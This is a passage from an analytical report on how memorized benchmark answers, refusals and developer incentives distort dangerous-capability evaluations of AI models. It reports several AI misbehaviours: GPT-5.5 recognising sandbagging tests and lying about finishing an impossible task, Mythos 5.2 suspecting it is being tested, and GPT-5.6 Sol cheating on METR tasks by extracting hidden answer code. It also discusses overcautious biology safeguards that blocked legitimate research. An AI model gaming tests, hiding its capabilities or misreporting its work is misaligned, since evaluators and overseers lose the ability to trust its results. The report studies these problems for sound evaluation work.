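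Limiting a test to recent flaws leaves few to use. Jang and colleagues had at most three flaws from after the cutoff of any model whose cutoff was known, so they did not calculate separate success rates for them. Cheng and colleagues tested models only on later cases, using 12 attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that control money on a blockchain. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, with up to eight attempts at each. This is good evidence that it did not simply recall those attacks, but 12 cases can't represent cybersecurity as a whole.

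Such a test also goes out of date. The Windows flaws from early 2026 were new to the models in Anthropic's study, but a model trained a year later may have been trained on several accounts of how to exploit them. If it scored higher on the same 21 flaws, an evaluator could not assume that it was better at building exploits.

### What outside tests confirm

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview separately. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up over earlier leading models, with a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. According to The Decoder, the simulations had no active defenders or security tools. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The Decoder's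 *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a newer version later completed all of AISI's simulations.

AISI's results support Anthropic's general claim that the model was unusually capable. They don't confirm the number of zero-days Anthropic reported or its N-day results, because AISI set different tasks.

The academic benchmarks are only partly independent. Anthropic ran the Claude trials for ExploitBench, and Lee and Brumley verified the results. Anthropic also ran the Mythos Preview trials for ExploitGym, where a Claude model was the only judge of whether an exploit had used the right flaw. Two judges from different companies reviewed most of the other models' results. The Claude judge agreed with human experts in 56 of 58 test cases and was too lenient in the other two, so it probably didn't change the overall results.

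### How patches change the weight of a memorized exploit

A memorized exploit is harmful only where systems still have the flaw, and it adds little if an attacker can simply download it. Let *u* be the share of systems that remain unpatched. Let *s*₁ and *s*₀ again be the chances of success with and without the model, where success now means that an attacker obtains a working exploit. The model then increases the chance that the attacker can break into a randomly chosen system by

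*u*(*s*₁ − *s*₀).

The figures below are invented, and *s*₁ is 50% throughout.

| Situation | Unpatched (*u*) | Chance without the model (*s*₀) | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days after the patch, no public exploit | 90% | 5% | 40.5 points |
| 30 days after the patch, no public exploit | 30% | 10% | 12 points |
| 60 days after the patch, exploit easy to download | 15% | 45% | 0.75 points |
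| 3 years later, exploit still easy to download | 1% | 45% | 0.05 points |
| 3 years later, exploit hard to find, on rarely updated equipment | 40% | 10% | 16 points |

A model helps attackers most in the first few days after a patch is released, but it can't have memorized an exploit that nobody has published. In the first two rows, it would have to build one. By the time a developer has trained and released a model that memorized a published exploit, many system owners will have installed the patch and most attackers will be able to download the code. Recalling an exploit will therefore usually help attackers much less than being able to build one from a new patch.

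The last row is the exception because the model may still be able to reproduce an exploit that has disappeared from the public web, and some equipment owners may never have installed the patch. Xiao and colleagues point to industrial control systems and medical devices, which are often hard to update. An evaluator who considered only office computers could dismiss a memorized exploit that still works on medical devices.

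Patching speed varies widely even for ordinary computers. Xiao and colleagues note that Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organization's enrolled devices, and doesn't force a restart until day 11. The 2017 WannaCry attack spread 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. Mythos Preview produced an exploit for Firefox within an hour of receiving a fix. Mozilla had made that fix public 18 days before it released the updated browser.

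The same test result can therefore deserve different weight at different times. The FreeBSD flaw in Anthropic's April account was a zero-day when the model found it. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, dates the flaw's publication to March 26, and flyingpenguin adds that FreeBSD released a patch the same day. Anthropic's announcement came 12 days later. The exploit became less dangerous as people installed the patch, but the discovery remained evidence that the model could find flaws, an ability the patch did not affect.

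An evaluator who counts a memorized exploit as a hazard should record when the patch came out, whether the exploit is still easy to obtain and how many systems remain exposed, then revisit the judgment as those facts change. A memorized laboratory procedure differs because no patch can stop it from working.

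## Deciding how much to discount a result

Evaluators have to decide how much weight to give a result once they know which questions leaked, how the model did on reworded versions, and what people could find without the model. The verdicts below apply only to answers that a leak or a source could have affected, and the other answers keep their full weight.

| Claim | Discount for an item leak | Discount for source exposure |
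|---|---|---|
| Supply | None if the answer is itself harmful, because a user can still obtain it. A proxy item doesn't test this claim. | None, because the model can pass on what it learned from any source. |
| Field | Partial. An answer that survives rewording shows knowledge of that fact, but the leaked questions no longer represent the rest of the field. | None, because reading papers and manuals is a normal way to learn a field. |
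| New problem | Full, because remembering a solution doesn't show an ability to find one. | Partial. Successes don't count if the source contained the solution, but they do if it gave only background. |
| Uplift | Partial. The help was real, but the model may help less with tasks that didn't leak. | None, because people benefit from the help however the model learned it. |

The uplift row leaves out public availability because people in the comparison group can already use public sources. A developer who also discounted the result because the information is public would subtract the effect of those sources twice.

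Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2 show how the verdicts apply to real scores. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. The model may have read about some of these flaws in training. That wouldn't weaken a claim that it can point an attacker to known flaws, but it would weaken a claim that it can find new ones. Even the gap between the two models could partly reflect more recent training data. A Mozilla engineer's comment is less precise but more relevant to new flaws. He said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in searches of Firefox, where earlier rounds had left fewer and subtler bugs to find.

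Web browsing raises the same issue. In July 2025, after further efforts to remove contamination, OpenAI lowered its o3 model's earlier score of 43% on an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, the test with errors inserted into published laboratory procedures. This is the right discount for the new-problem claim. For the supply claim, an evaluator should exclude only pages that contain the test's answers and let the model read the published procedures.

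### Why low scores are easier to interpret

If contamination changes a test score, the score usually goes up. In the formula for a contaminated test, a leak adds *c*(*m* − *g*), which is positive whenever the model does better on leaked questions than it would have without the leak.

Suppose the answers to 30% of a test's questions leaked, and experts average 55%. A model that scores 37% has a true accuracy of 37% if the leak had no effect and 10% if it memorized every leaked answer, so it falls short of the experts in both cases. A model that scores 65% has a true accuracy between 50% and 65%, so it may or may not match them.

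When a test has leaked, failing it is stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is 50% likely to have a dangerous ability. A model with the ability would pass the test 99% of the time, and one without it would pass 60% of the time because of the leaks. A pass raises the evaluator's estimate to only 62%, while a failure lowers it to about 2%.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that all the models shown scored below the 54% that experts achieved by consensus on the open-ended ProtocolQA questions. The 108 questions come from common published procedures, which the models had probably encountered in training, and that exposure should have helped them. The low scores are therefore fairly good evidence that the models couldn't match a group of experts at this task, but much weaker evidence that they couldn't help a novice, who may need less than an expert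 panel can provide. A low score can rule out a danger only if the test is no harder than what the attacker needs the model to do.

The evaluator must also have tried seriously to get a high score. In its playbook, OpenAI cites AISI tests in which a tenfold increase in the model's token budget, the amount of text it could process, improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget. A small budget can therefore make a score too low, and the evaluator can't assume that this cancels out any inflation from leaked questions.

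### When a low score can mislead

Refusals are the most common exception. In its assessment of a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, SecureBio compared several models on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and almost never refused. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 scored higher on the questions they answered, but Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%.

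An evaluator can count refusals as failures, leave them out or count them as successes. Let *r* be the share of questions refused and *a* the accuracy on the rest. The model's accuracy without refusals must then lie between

(1 − *r*)*a* and (1 − *r*)*a* + *r*.

If a model is right on 70% of the questions it answers but refuses 35% of the test, the share of all questions it could answer correctly is between 45.5% and 80.5%. If it refuses 90%, the range is 7% to 97%, which is almost no information. Leaving refusals out gives 70% in both cases, but that estimate is accurate only if the refused questions are as easy for the model as the others, and a model may refuse mainly the most specialized ones.

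OpenAI reports both the original score on an unpublished test of practical laboratory knowledge and the score with every refusal or evasive answer counted as correct. If even the higher score is below the threshold, refusals can't be why the model fell short. Otherwise, the evaluator needs a version of the model that refuses less. OpenAI gave such versions of GPT-5.5 to AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

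A model can refuse a request and still give the user correct information. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 wholly or partly refused 23% of attempts at one hazardous design task, but typically submitted a partly correct answer even in those attempts. On another set of tasks, the model sometimes declined the request and offered a supposedly safer alternative, but included correct answers to the original question. SecureBio's corrected scores excluded every attempt that contained a refusal, even if it earned credit. Excluding them is reasonable for estimating ability, but under the supply claim an evaluator should score whatever information the user received.

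Training a model to avoid known test questions can also produce a low score. SecureBio maintains 542 prompts, divided into those that models should refuse and those they should answer, to guide developers' decisions about training data and refusals. A model trained directly on the prompts it should refuse might still answer different questions about the same material. In that case *m* is lower than *g*, and contamination lowers the score, whether or not the developer intended it.

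The warning sign is a lower score on leaked questions than on comparable new ones. Evaluators can check for it with private questions, like the 122 that Li and colleagues withheld from WMDP.

### Apollo's test of GPT-5.5

A model may also recognize a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, tested GPT-5.5 for this. Apollo led the model to understand that high scores might block its release or trigger unlearning (training meant to remove an ability), then compared the results with those from questions without that incentive.

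GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly on both versions of one test, with and without an incentive to do badly. On another test, where it had a reason to score below 50%, it scored 99.6%. Apollo said GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model it had tested that did not sandbag on any task in this group.

However, when the model had an incentive to do badly on the second test, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 52% of responses, compared with 0% without the incentive. Some responses explicitly identified a test for sandbagging or deception. A model that knows evaluators are looking for sandbagging may answer honestly for that reason, but behave differently on an ordinary biology test.

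The other 48% of responses, which showed no clear signs of suspicion, are more reassuring. The model got only 0.4% of all answers wrong, so even if every error were in this group, its accuracy there would still be about 99%. The high score therefore doesn't depend on the cases where the model voiced suspicion. But this assumes that the model writes down its suspicions, and a model could recognize a test without mentioning it.

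Apollo's result makes sandbagging a less likely explanation for GPT-5.5's low scores elsewhere, but it doesn't rule it out. Although the model behaved well on the sandbagging test, in another Apollo test it lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

Other models are also expressing more suspicion that they are being tested. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, did so more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behavior in real use harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had already noted that its risk assessment was limited because models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

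### Choosing safeguards in the 200-question example

The developer with 60 leaked questions has two scores to compare with the experts' 55%. The score after rewording, 54.5%, applies a partial discount, and the score on the 140 unleaked questions, 50%, applies a full one. Their 95% intervals are about 48% to 61% and about 42% to 58%, so neither score rules out that the model matches the experts.

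Suppose that before the test the developer considered every true accuracy from 0% to 100% equally likely (a flat prior), and that the experts' average is exactly 55%. The chance that the model's true accuracy is at least 55% is then about 44% based on the first score and 12% based on the second.

Whether a 12% chance justifies safeguards depends on the costs of being wrong. Let *p* be the chance that the model reaches the baseline, *M* the cost of missing a hazard and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Releasing the model without safeguards has an expected cost of *pM*, and adding them has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Safeguards are the cheaper choice when

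*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If missing a hazard is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when the chance of a hazard is above 10%. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. The table gives a false alarm a weight of 1.

| Score used | Chance of reaching 55% | Missed hazard costs 9: without / with safeguards | Missed hazard costs 4: without / with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
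| 54.5%, partial discount | 44% | 3.96 / 0.56 | 1.76 / 0.56 |
| 50%, full discount | 12% | 1.08 / 0.88 | 0.48 / 0.88 |

If a missed hazard is nine times as bad as a false alarm, both scores justify safeguards, so the developer doesn't need to settle how much to discount the leaked questions. If it is four times as bad, only the higher score justifies them. The size of the discount can affect the decision only when a missed hazard is between about 1.3 and 7.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

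In that range, the developer should use the 50% score, which is the better estimate for the field claim. The developer still has to decide the supply claim separately, based on whether any recalled answer is itself dangerous.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The calculation treats a model as hazardous once it reaches the expert average of 55%. That threshold is a convention, since a model slightly below it may be almost as helpful as one slightly above. The calculation also assumes that safeguards prevent the harm completely and that no other evidence bears on the decision. A developer whose earlier models scored about 30%, for example, would have reason to start with a lower estimate than the flat prior gives.

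The simple calculation of a margin of error also assumes that the questions are an independent random sample of the field, but real tests often group them. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions about 52 unpublished laboratory procedures, with three questions on each. A model that misunderstands one procedure may miss all three, so the true margin of error is wider than the simple calculation gives for 156 questions.

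Published margins can also be too narrow because they don't fully account for variation between questions. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score on the 322-question Virology Capabilities Test as 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3 points. That margin reflects how little the score varied between repeated runs of the same questions, and a different set of 322 questions could easily move the score by several points. OpenAI warns that its own intervals cover chance variation between attempts but not all the variation between problems.

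The expert baseline isn't exact either. In 2025, OpenAI reported an average human score of 40% on 350 virology questions from SecureBio. In 2026, it reported a median expert score of 22.1% on a set described in the same way. If the experts' 55% in the example had a standard error of four points, the chance calculated from the unleaked questions would rise from 12% to about 19%, almost enough to justify safeguards at four to one.

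The choice of baseline can matter more than the discount. OpenAI reported two expert baselines for ProtocolQA, a consensus score of 54% and a median score of 42%. A model that got 70 of 140 questions right would have about a 17% chance of truly matching the consensus score and a 97% chance of truly matching the median. The developer should therefore choose the baseline before seeing the results.

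### How developers have classified uncertain models

OpenAI faced this kind of uncertainty in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out multi-step tasks. A system met the company's "High" threshold for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but rated it "High" as a precaution and applied the corresponding safeguards.

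The evidence was mixed. The system scored below both expert baselines on ProtocolQA. SecureBio chose ten other questions because they required extensive literature searches and o3 usually got them wrong. The system answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that had fewer restrictions. They thought it could compress days of research into minutes, especially for people with laboratory experience. But it gave wrong details that could make a semi-experienced person lose months of work.

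OpenAI's main reason was that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold. Each improvement might look minor, it argued, but together they could take a model across. This is a good argument against comparing each release only with the one before. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI decided in advance that a 30-point rise on a set of biochemistry tests would call for further investigation. The model improved by 1.35 points over GPT-5.4, and the Pro version improved by 8.29. Four consecutive gains of 8.29 points would total more than 30, but none would trigger an investigation.

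Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without comprehensive safeguards. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises the decision to act without definitive evidence as a model for other developers. OpenAI gave the same reasons when it rated gpt-5-thinking "High", and it later gave GPT-5.5 the same rating.

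Anthropic had reasoned similarly a few months earlier. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company couldn't rule out uplift at the level covered by ASL-3, its stricter set of safeguards, so it released the model with those safeguards. Under a rule like this, a developer that sees an ambiguous high score must act unless it has good evidence that the model lacks the capability.

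Anthropic has been slower to apply its next threshold, CB-2. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the extremely specialized expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. This combines the new-problem and uplift claims, so remembering published work isn't enough. In an outside review, MCNAIR explains that Anthropic based its decision not to apply CB-2 to Mythos 5.1 mostly on exercises with people. The model had failed to provide the strategic judgment, original ideas and well-calibrated advice that a team would need.

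The November 2026 system card for Mythos 5.2 reached the same verdict, although the model's results were stronger. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the card's account of exercises in which teams used the model on scientific problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often rated small variations on existing work as more original than they were. These results suggest that the model was much better at finding and analyzing published research than at producing a workable new idea, which supports Anthropic's decision.

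The reviewer agrees with the decision but wants to know what result would have changed it, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether the next improvement would change the decision. OpenAI set such a threshold for a protein task in the GPT-5.5 tests, where 50% correct would have caused concern. The model had to identify the one working protein among five candidates, without knowing that there was only one, and scored 0.4% over sets of four attempts. Picking one candidate at random would succeed at least once in four attempts about 59% of the time. A score so far below guessing suggests that the model usually selected several candidates or none, so the result may only partly reflect an inability to tell them apart.

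A classification can also become more certain as evidence accumulates. OpenAI first said that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that the model had reached it. Separating "we can't rule it out" from "we have found it" shows readers how strong the evidence is, even when both findings lead to safeguards.

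### The costs of too much caution

If memorized answers make a harmless model look dangerous, researchers in the fields the safeguards cover may lose the most. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) credits models of this kind with proposing new hypotheses and speeding up the development of treatments. Anthropic also said in that June announcement that it had set Fable 5's safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average across all users, but the rate among biologists could be much higher.

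Anthropic soon relaxed these safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Help Net Security adds that Fable 5.2 had about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. If the second cut started from the level the first one reached, about 9% of the original blocks remain. If the safeguards in 5.2 are as robust as those in 5.1, as Anthropic says, the blocks removed in that update had hindered legitimate users without providing much protection.

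Giving vetted users separate access can reduce the harm of a false alarm. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two forms. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and organizations doing beneficial work can apply for Mythos. If such an arrangement halved the harm of a false alarm in the 200-question example, missing a real danger would be eight times as harmful as a false alarm, instead of four times. The developer should then add safeguards when the chance of a dangerous capability is above 11%, so the 12% chance would just justify them. Independent researchers and small laboratories that can't get through the vetting would benefit less.

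Delaying a release also causes losses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's safety requirements slow releases, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards. A delay postpones the model's benefits, including its use in finding and repairing software flaws. Those losses belong in *F*, even if they are harder to picture than an attack.

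False alarms can also make later warnings less credible. If a developer adds safeguards to every model with a 10% chance of being dangerous, about nine in ten of those models won't need them. That policy may be sensible if missing a dangerous model is at least nine times as bad as restricting a safe one, but people who hear ten announcements of "high" risk and see no disaster may ignore the eleventh, even though the safeguards may have prevented one. Developers can protect their credibility by stating how likely they think the danger is and what evidence would make them lower the rating.

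Better testing can reduce false alarms without increasing missed hazards. If the developer in the example wrote 400 new questions and the model again got half right, the chance that it truly matches the experts would fall from 12% to about 1%, given the same flat prior and exact baseline. That would be too low for the field claim to justify safeguards at either cost ratio.

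## How developers could misuse the argument, and how to check

Developers usually test their own models for dangerous capabilities and decide how much to discount the results, even though they have a stake in the outcome. In the 200-question example, the same questions gave scores of 63.5%, 54.5% and 50%, depending on how memorization was treated. The first score is above the experts' average of 55%, and the other two are below it. A developer could therefore choose the treatment that gave the verdict it wanted.

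A developer could misuse the argument in at least five ways. Each resembles a legitimate practice, so a reader needs a check that distinguishes the misuse from the legitimate practice.

| Move | Legitimate practice it resembles | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss an alarming score as memorization | Discounting leaked questions | Possible, but no clear case |
| Count remembered answers on leaderboards but not in risk reports | Treating different claims differently | Developers have quoted inflated general scores, but there is no clear case of the combination |
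| Remove only the tested knowledge and cite the lower score | Filtering a whole hazardous subject out of the training data | Possible, but no clear case |
| Let an inflated score stand to attract attention or justify restricted access | Warning about a real danger while withholding details | Disputed |
| Replace a test once the model passes it | Retiring a test that no longer tells models apart | Developers do replace tests, but there is no clear case of doing so to hide a danger |

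A developer who did any of this quietly would leave few public traces, so the missing cases are only mildly reassuring.

### Dismissing an alarming score

A score above a capability threshold can delay a release or require the developer to add safeguards that block paying customers. A developer who can attribute the score to memorization avoids both.

European rules give developers another reason to want low scores, because a few points can help decide whether outsiders test a model. Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories that develop the most capable general-purpose models normally have to bring in independent evaluators as well as test the models themselves. They can skip the outside tests if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than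 the earlier one on a set of quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.

This comparison can mislead even an honest developer. Suppose the earlier model has a true accuracy of 40% but scores 58% because it memorized leaked questions. A new model trained without the leaked questions, with a true accuracy of 55%, would score lower even though its true accuracy is 15 points higher. The Commission asks developers to leave a wide safety margin for measurement errors, but comparing the models on questions that neither has seen would correct this error more reliably.

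A developer misusing the argument in a risk report would probably write just one sentence, saying that the benchmark is public, so the high score likely reflects memorization. The developer would not report how many questions had leaked or the score without them. An honest developer would report both figures, along with the results on reworded questions, and would say which claim the lower score supports.

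When a developer dismisses a high score on hazardous knowledge as memorization, an outsider can ask the model for the same information in new words and have experts mark the replies. If the replies are still correct and harmful, memorization doesn't make the model any safer, even if it explains the score.

Amazon and Reflection did not use this excuse for their models' knowledge scores. The closest case is OpenAI's decision in July 2025 to lower o3's score on ProtocolQA after removing contamination. But OpenAI rated its new ChatGPT agent "High" for biology the same month, so it wasn't using the lower score to avoid safeguards.

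### Using one rule for sales and another for risk

Developers have an incentive to report high scores on general benchmarks, which attract customers and investors, and low scores on tests of hazardous knowledge, where high scores bring restrictions. A developer might therefore count leaked questions in the coding or science score it advertises but remove them from the hazard test in its risk report, and each document could look reasonable by itself.

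Suppose the developer in the example also gives its model a 500-question science exam, and 100 of the questions had leaked. The model gets 95 of those right and 280 of the other 400.

| Treatment of leaked questions | Science exam | Hazardous-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| Count them in both | 75% | 63.5% |
| Drop them from both | 70% | 50% |
| Drop them from the exam only | 70% | 63.5% |
| Drop them from the hazard test only | 75% | 50% |

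A developer can honestly treat leaked questions differently in the two scores. People read the exam score as a sign of how well the model knows science, which is a field claim, so the leaked questions should be removed, giving 70%. If the hazard score supports a supply claim and the answers are harmful in themselves, the leaked questions should stay, giving 63.5%. The self-serving combination keeps them in the exam score and removes them from the hazard score, giving 75% and 50%, and none of the four claims justifies it.

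A reader can compare the sales announcement with the risk report to see whether the developer applied the same rule to leaked questions in both. This works only if both documents give the share of leaked questions and the scores with and without them.

Developers have certainly done half of this by quoting inflated SWE-bench Verified scores for many models, though that doesn't show they knew how much the leaks had helped. Anthropic later excluded apparently memorized tasks from the headline figure for Claude Opus 4.7 instead. No public evidence shows a developer quoting the inflated score for a model while applying a stricter discount to the same model's hazard score.

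### Removing only what the test covers

A developer can also lower a hazard score by changing the model. A developer that knows which facts a test covers can filter them out of the training data or train the model to forget them, without removing the rest of the subject. Its report would describe this as a safety measure and show a large drop in the model's score on a well-known benchmark.

The trick works because a test covers only a sample of the field. For example, a model that knows 60% of a hazardous field with 1,000 facts should score about 70% on a public four-choice test of 200 of them, since it will also guess right on about a quarter of the questions it can't answer. If the developer removes exactly the 200 tested facts, the score falls 45 points, to 25%. On new questions from the whole field, the model would still score about 61%, a drop of nine points.

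Removing a subject more broadly is a legitimate safeguard, as in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, lists filtering training data among its example measures. Developers should also delete copies of the test from their training data. The Commission's code mentions canary strings for this purpose, unique lines of text that test writers put in their files so that developers can find and exclude them. Deleting leaked questions makes the test a fairer sample of what the model knows, unlike deleting the tested facts, which makes it a worse one.

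An evaluator can check whether the developer removed the whole subject or only the tested facts by asking new questions drawn from all of it. In the imaginary field, 40 questions would be enough, because a score near 61% would have a margin of error of about 15 points and would be hard to confuse with 25%. The developer must not see the questions beforehand. Li and colleagues ran such a check with the 122 questions they had withheld from WMDP. The evaluator should also train the model a little further, because knowledge that was only suppressed may return quickly.

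### Letting an inflated score stand

An alarming score can be good for business too. It can make the developer look ahead of its competitors and justify selling access to a few customers at a high price. Restricted access also leaves fewer people able to check the claim. A developer exploiting this would report one dramatic number with no breakdown and say the rest of the evidence is secret.

But a developer that has found something dangerous may produce a very similar report, because it can't publish working attacks on unpatched software and may have good reason to limit who can use the model. The difference is that an honest developer's claims become easier to check as the reasons for secrecy expire. Outsiders can ask for a count of distinct successes, results on problems newer than the model and a date for releasing the withheld details. They can also ask an independent group to test the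 model.

Critics accused Anthropic of this kind of overselling when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a blog post published six days after the launch, makes the fullest case. It points to Anthropic's commercial interest: the model's list price was five times that of Claude Opus 4.6, and $100 million of the $104 million Anthropic pledged to its defensive program was credits for using the model.

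The critic's best evidence comes from a test on Firefox. Anthropic gave the model 50 types of crash in the browser's JavaScript engine, all of which Opus 4.6 had found earlier, and gave it five attempts at each. The test left out the sandbox that normally contains an attack. The model gained full code execution in 181 of the 250 attempts (72.4%) and partial control in another 29. But almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already patched. When Anthropic removed those two, the rate fell to 4.4%.

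Both percentages came from Anthropic's own technical report on the model, so the company did not hide the weakness. But flyingpenguin traces the "181" working exploits in the launch announcement to this test, and a reader could easily take them for attacks on 181 different flaws. Repetition inflated the number, not memorized answers. An attacker with many crashes to choose from needs only one that works, and 72.4% is a fair guide to how often the model could find one when there were two good candidates among them. The 4.4% is a better guide to how the model would do with harder material.

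flyingpenguin goes further and calls the advance little more than a rounding error. One argument is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 could pick out the same two flaws, though it couldn't turn them into exploits. This undersells the difference, because writing the exploit is what turns a crash into a break-in. The post also objects that CyberGym, on which Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%, gives models a description of each flaw. That is a sound objection to using the score as evidence of finding unknown flaws.

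The security company AISLE supplied another argument when it reported that all eight of the other models it tested, one of them very small and cheap, could detect the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had showcased. But AISLE had given them the relevant piece of code with hints, while Mythos Preview had searched for the flaw on its own. Only one of the eight fully succeeded on the more subtle OpenBSD flaw. When Semgrep, another security company, gave Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the right files without hints, neither found either flaw. AISLE and Semgrep both sell tools for finding flaws, so they, like Anthropic, had a commercial interest.

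The maintainer of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, reported that Mythos Preview had found only one minor vulnerability in its code. But Mozilla credited the model with 271 of the 423 security bugs it fixed in Firefox that April. These results are compatible, because cURL is a smaller program and had already been checked with many other AI tools. Mozilla's count weakens flyingpenguin's early complaint that no partner had confirmed a finding.

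The critics were right that readers could not properly check the launch claims and that the "181" was misleading without its breakdown. But Mozilla's count, AISI's tests and the ExploitBench results make it unlikely that the advance was merely marketing. There is also no evidence in the record that Anthropic knowingly relied on memorized answers, and it had turned to zero-days partly to rule out memorization. It also disclosed that the model failed in a simulated industrial network and found no new exploits in a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

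### Replacing a test the model has passed

When a model reaches the top of a benchmark, the developer may want a harder one. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the ten national and regional members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to watch for saturated tests, on which high scores no longer separate the best models. According to flyingpenguin, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 both scored 100% on the 35 Cybench exercises that Anthropic ran, and the company called the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative".

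A saturated test can't rank the models that pass it, but it still shows that they can do what it requires. A developer that once treated that level of performance as a warning could announce that the old test has become too easy and that its model scores only 30% on the new one. Readers would see a low score and might not notice that the model had reached the earlier warning level.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends starting with tests that take few resources and might show a model lacks a dangerous ability, then moving to more precise tests if the results are inconclusive or worrying. Under this approach, passing the first test is the reason to run the second, and the developer should report both results. If the developer discounts the first result, it should explain why, for example by showing that the model passed because the questions had leaked.

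Running an older model on both tests exposes a hidden change of standard. Suppose a developer said that 60% on the old test would be cause for concern, and released a model that scored 58%. Its next model scores 92%, so the developer switches tests and reports 30% on the new one. If the older model scores only 12% on the new test, the 30% looks low only because the new test is harder, and the new model is well past the level that used to worry the developer.

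The new test may also be so hard that failing it doesn't show a model lacks the dangerous capability. In its advice on testing safeguards, the U.S. AI Safety Institute says that stand-in tasks should be at least as easy as the real harm. The same reasoning applies to capability tests, because a model that can't design a new attack may still help someone carry out a known one.

Anthropic switched from Cybench to harder, more realistic tasks, drew a more alarming conclusion from them and restricted the model. That doesn't fit the pattern of misuse, because a developer trying to avoid safeguards would want a less alarming conclusion and fewer restrictions.

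### METR's three time horizons

METR set a useful precedent for reporting a doubtful score in June 2026, when it published its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. As with GPT-5.4, METR measured the length of task the model could complete half of the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one case it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and in others it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

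METR gave three estimates, depending on how it treated the cheating. The right-hand column applies the same three treatments to the leaked questions in the 200-question example.

| Treatment of doubtful successes | METR's time horizon | 95% interval | The 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 35% |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 50% |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range | 63.5% |

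The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same model behavior. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement. If it had published only the 11.3-hour estimate, readers could not have known how much the result depended on how METR counted cheating.

Counting leaked answers as failures usually understates a model's ability. The model in the example would probably have answered about 30 of the 60 leaked questions correctly without the leak, so 35% is a lower limit. Excluding the leaked questions works better in that example because 140 comparable questions remain. Exclusion worked badly for METR because it removed all the data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. The same could happen on a hazard test if the leaked questions were also the hardest. The remaining score would then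 not measure the model's ability on difficult problems well, and the evaluator would need new questions.

METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, not on a choice among the three estimates. But OpenAI had supplied the benchmark scores, so METR's judgment was not fully independent of the company.

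METR disclosed another limit on its independence. It had signed a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. METR says both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material, and that it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result. Even so, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Because the approval clause is public, readers can consider it when deciding how much weight to give the report.

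### What official guidance asks for

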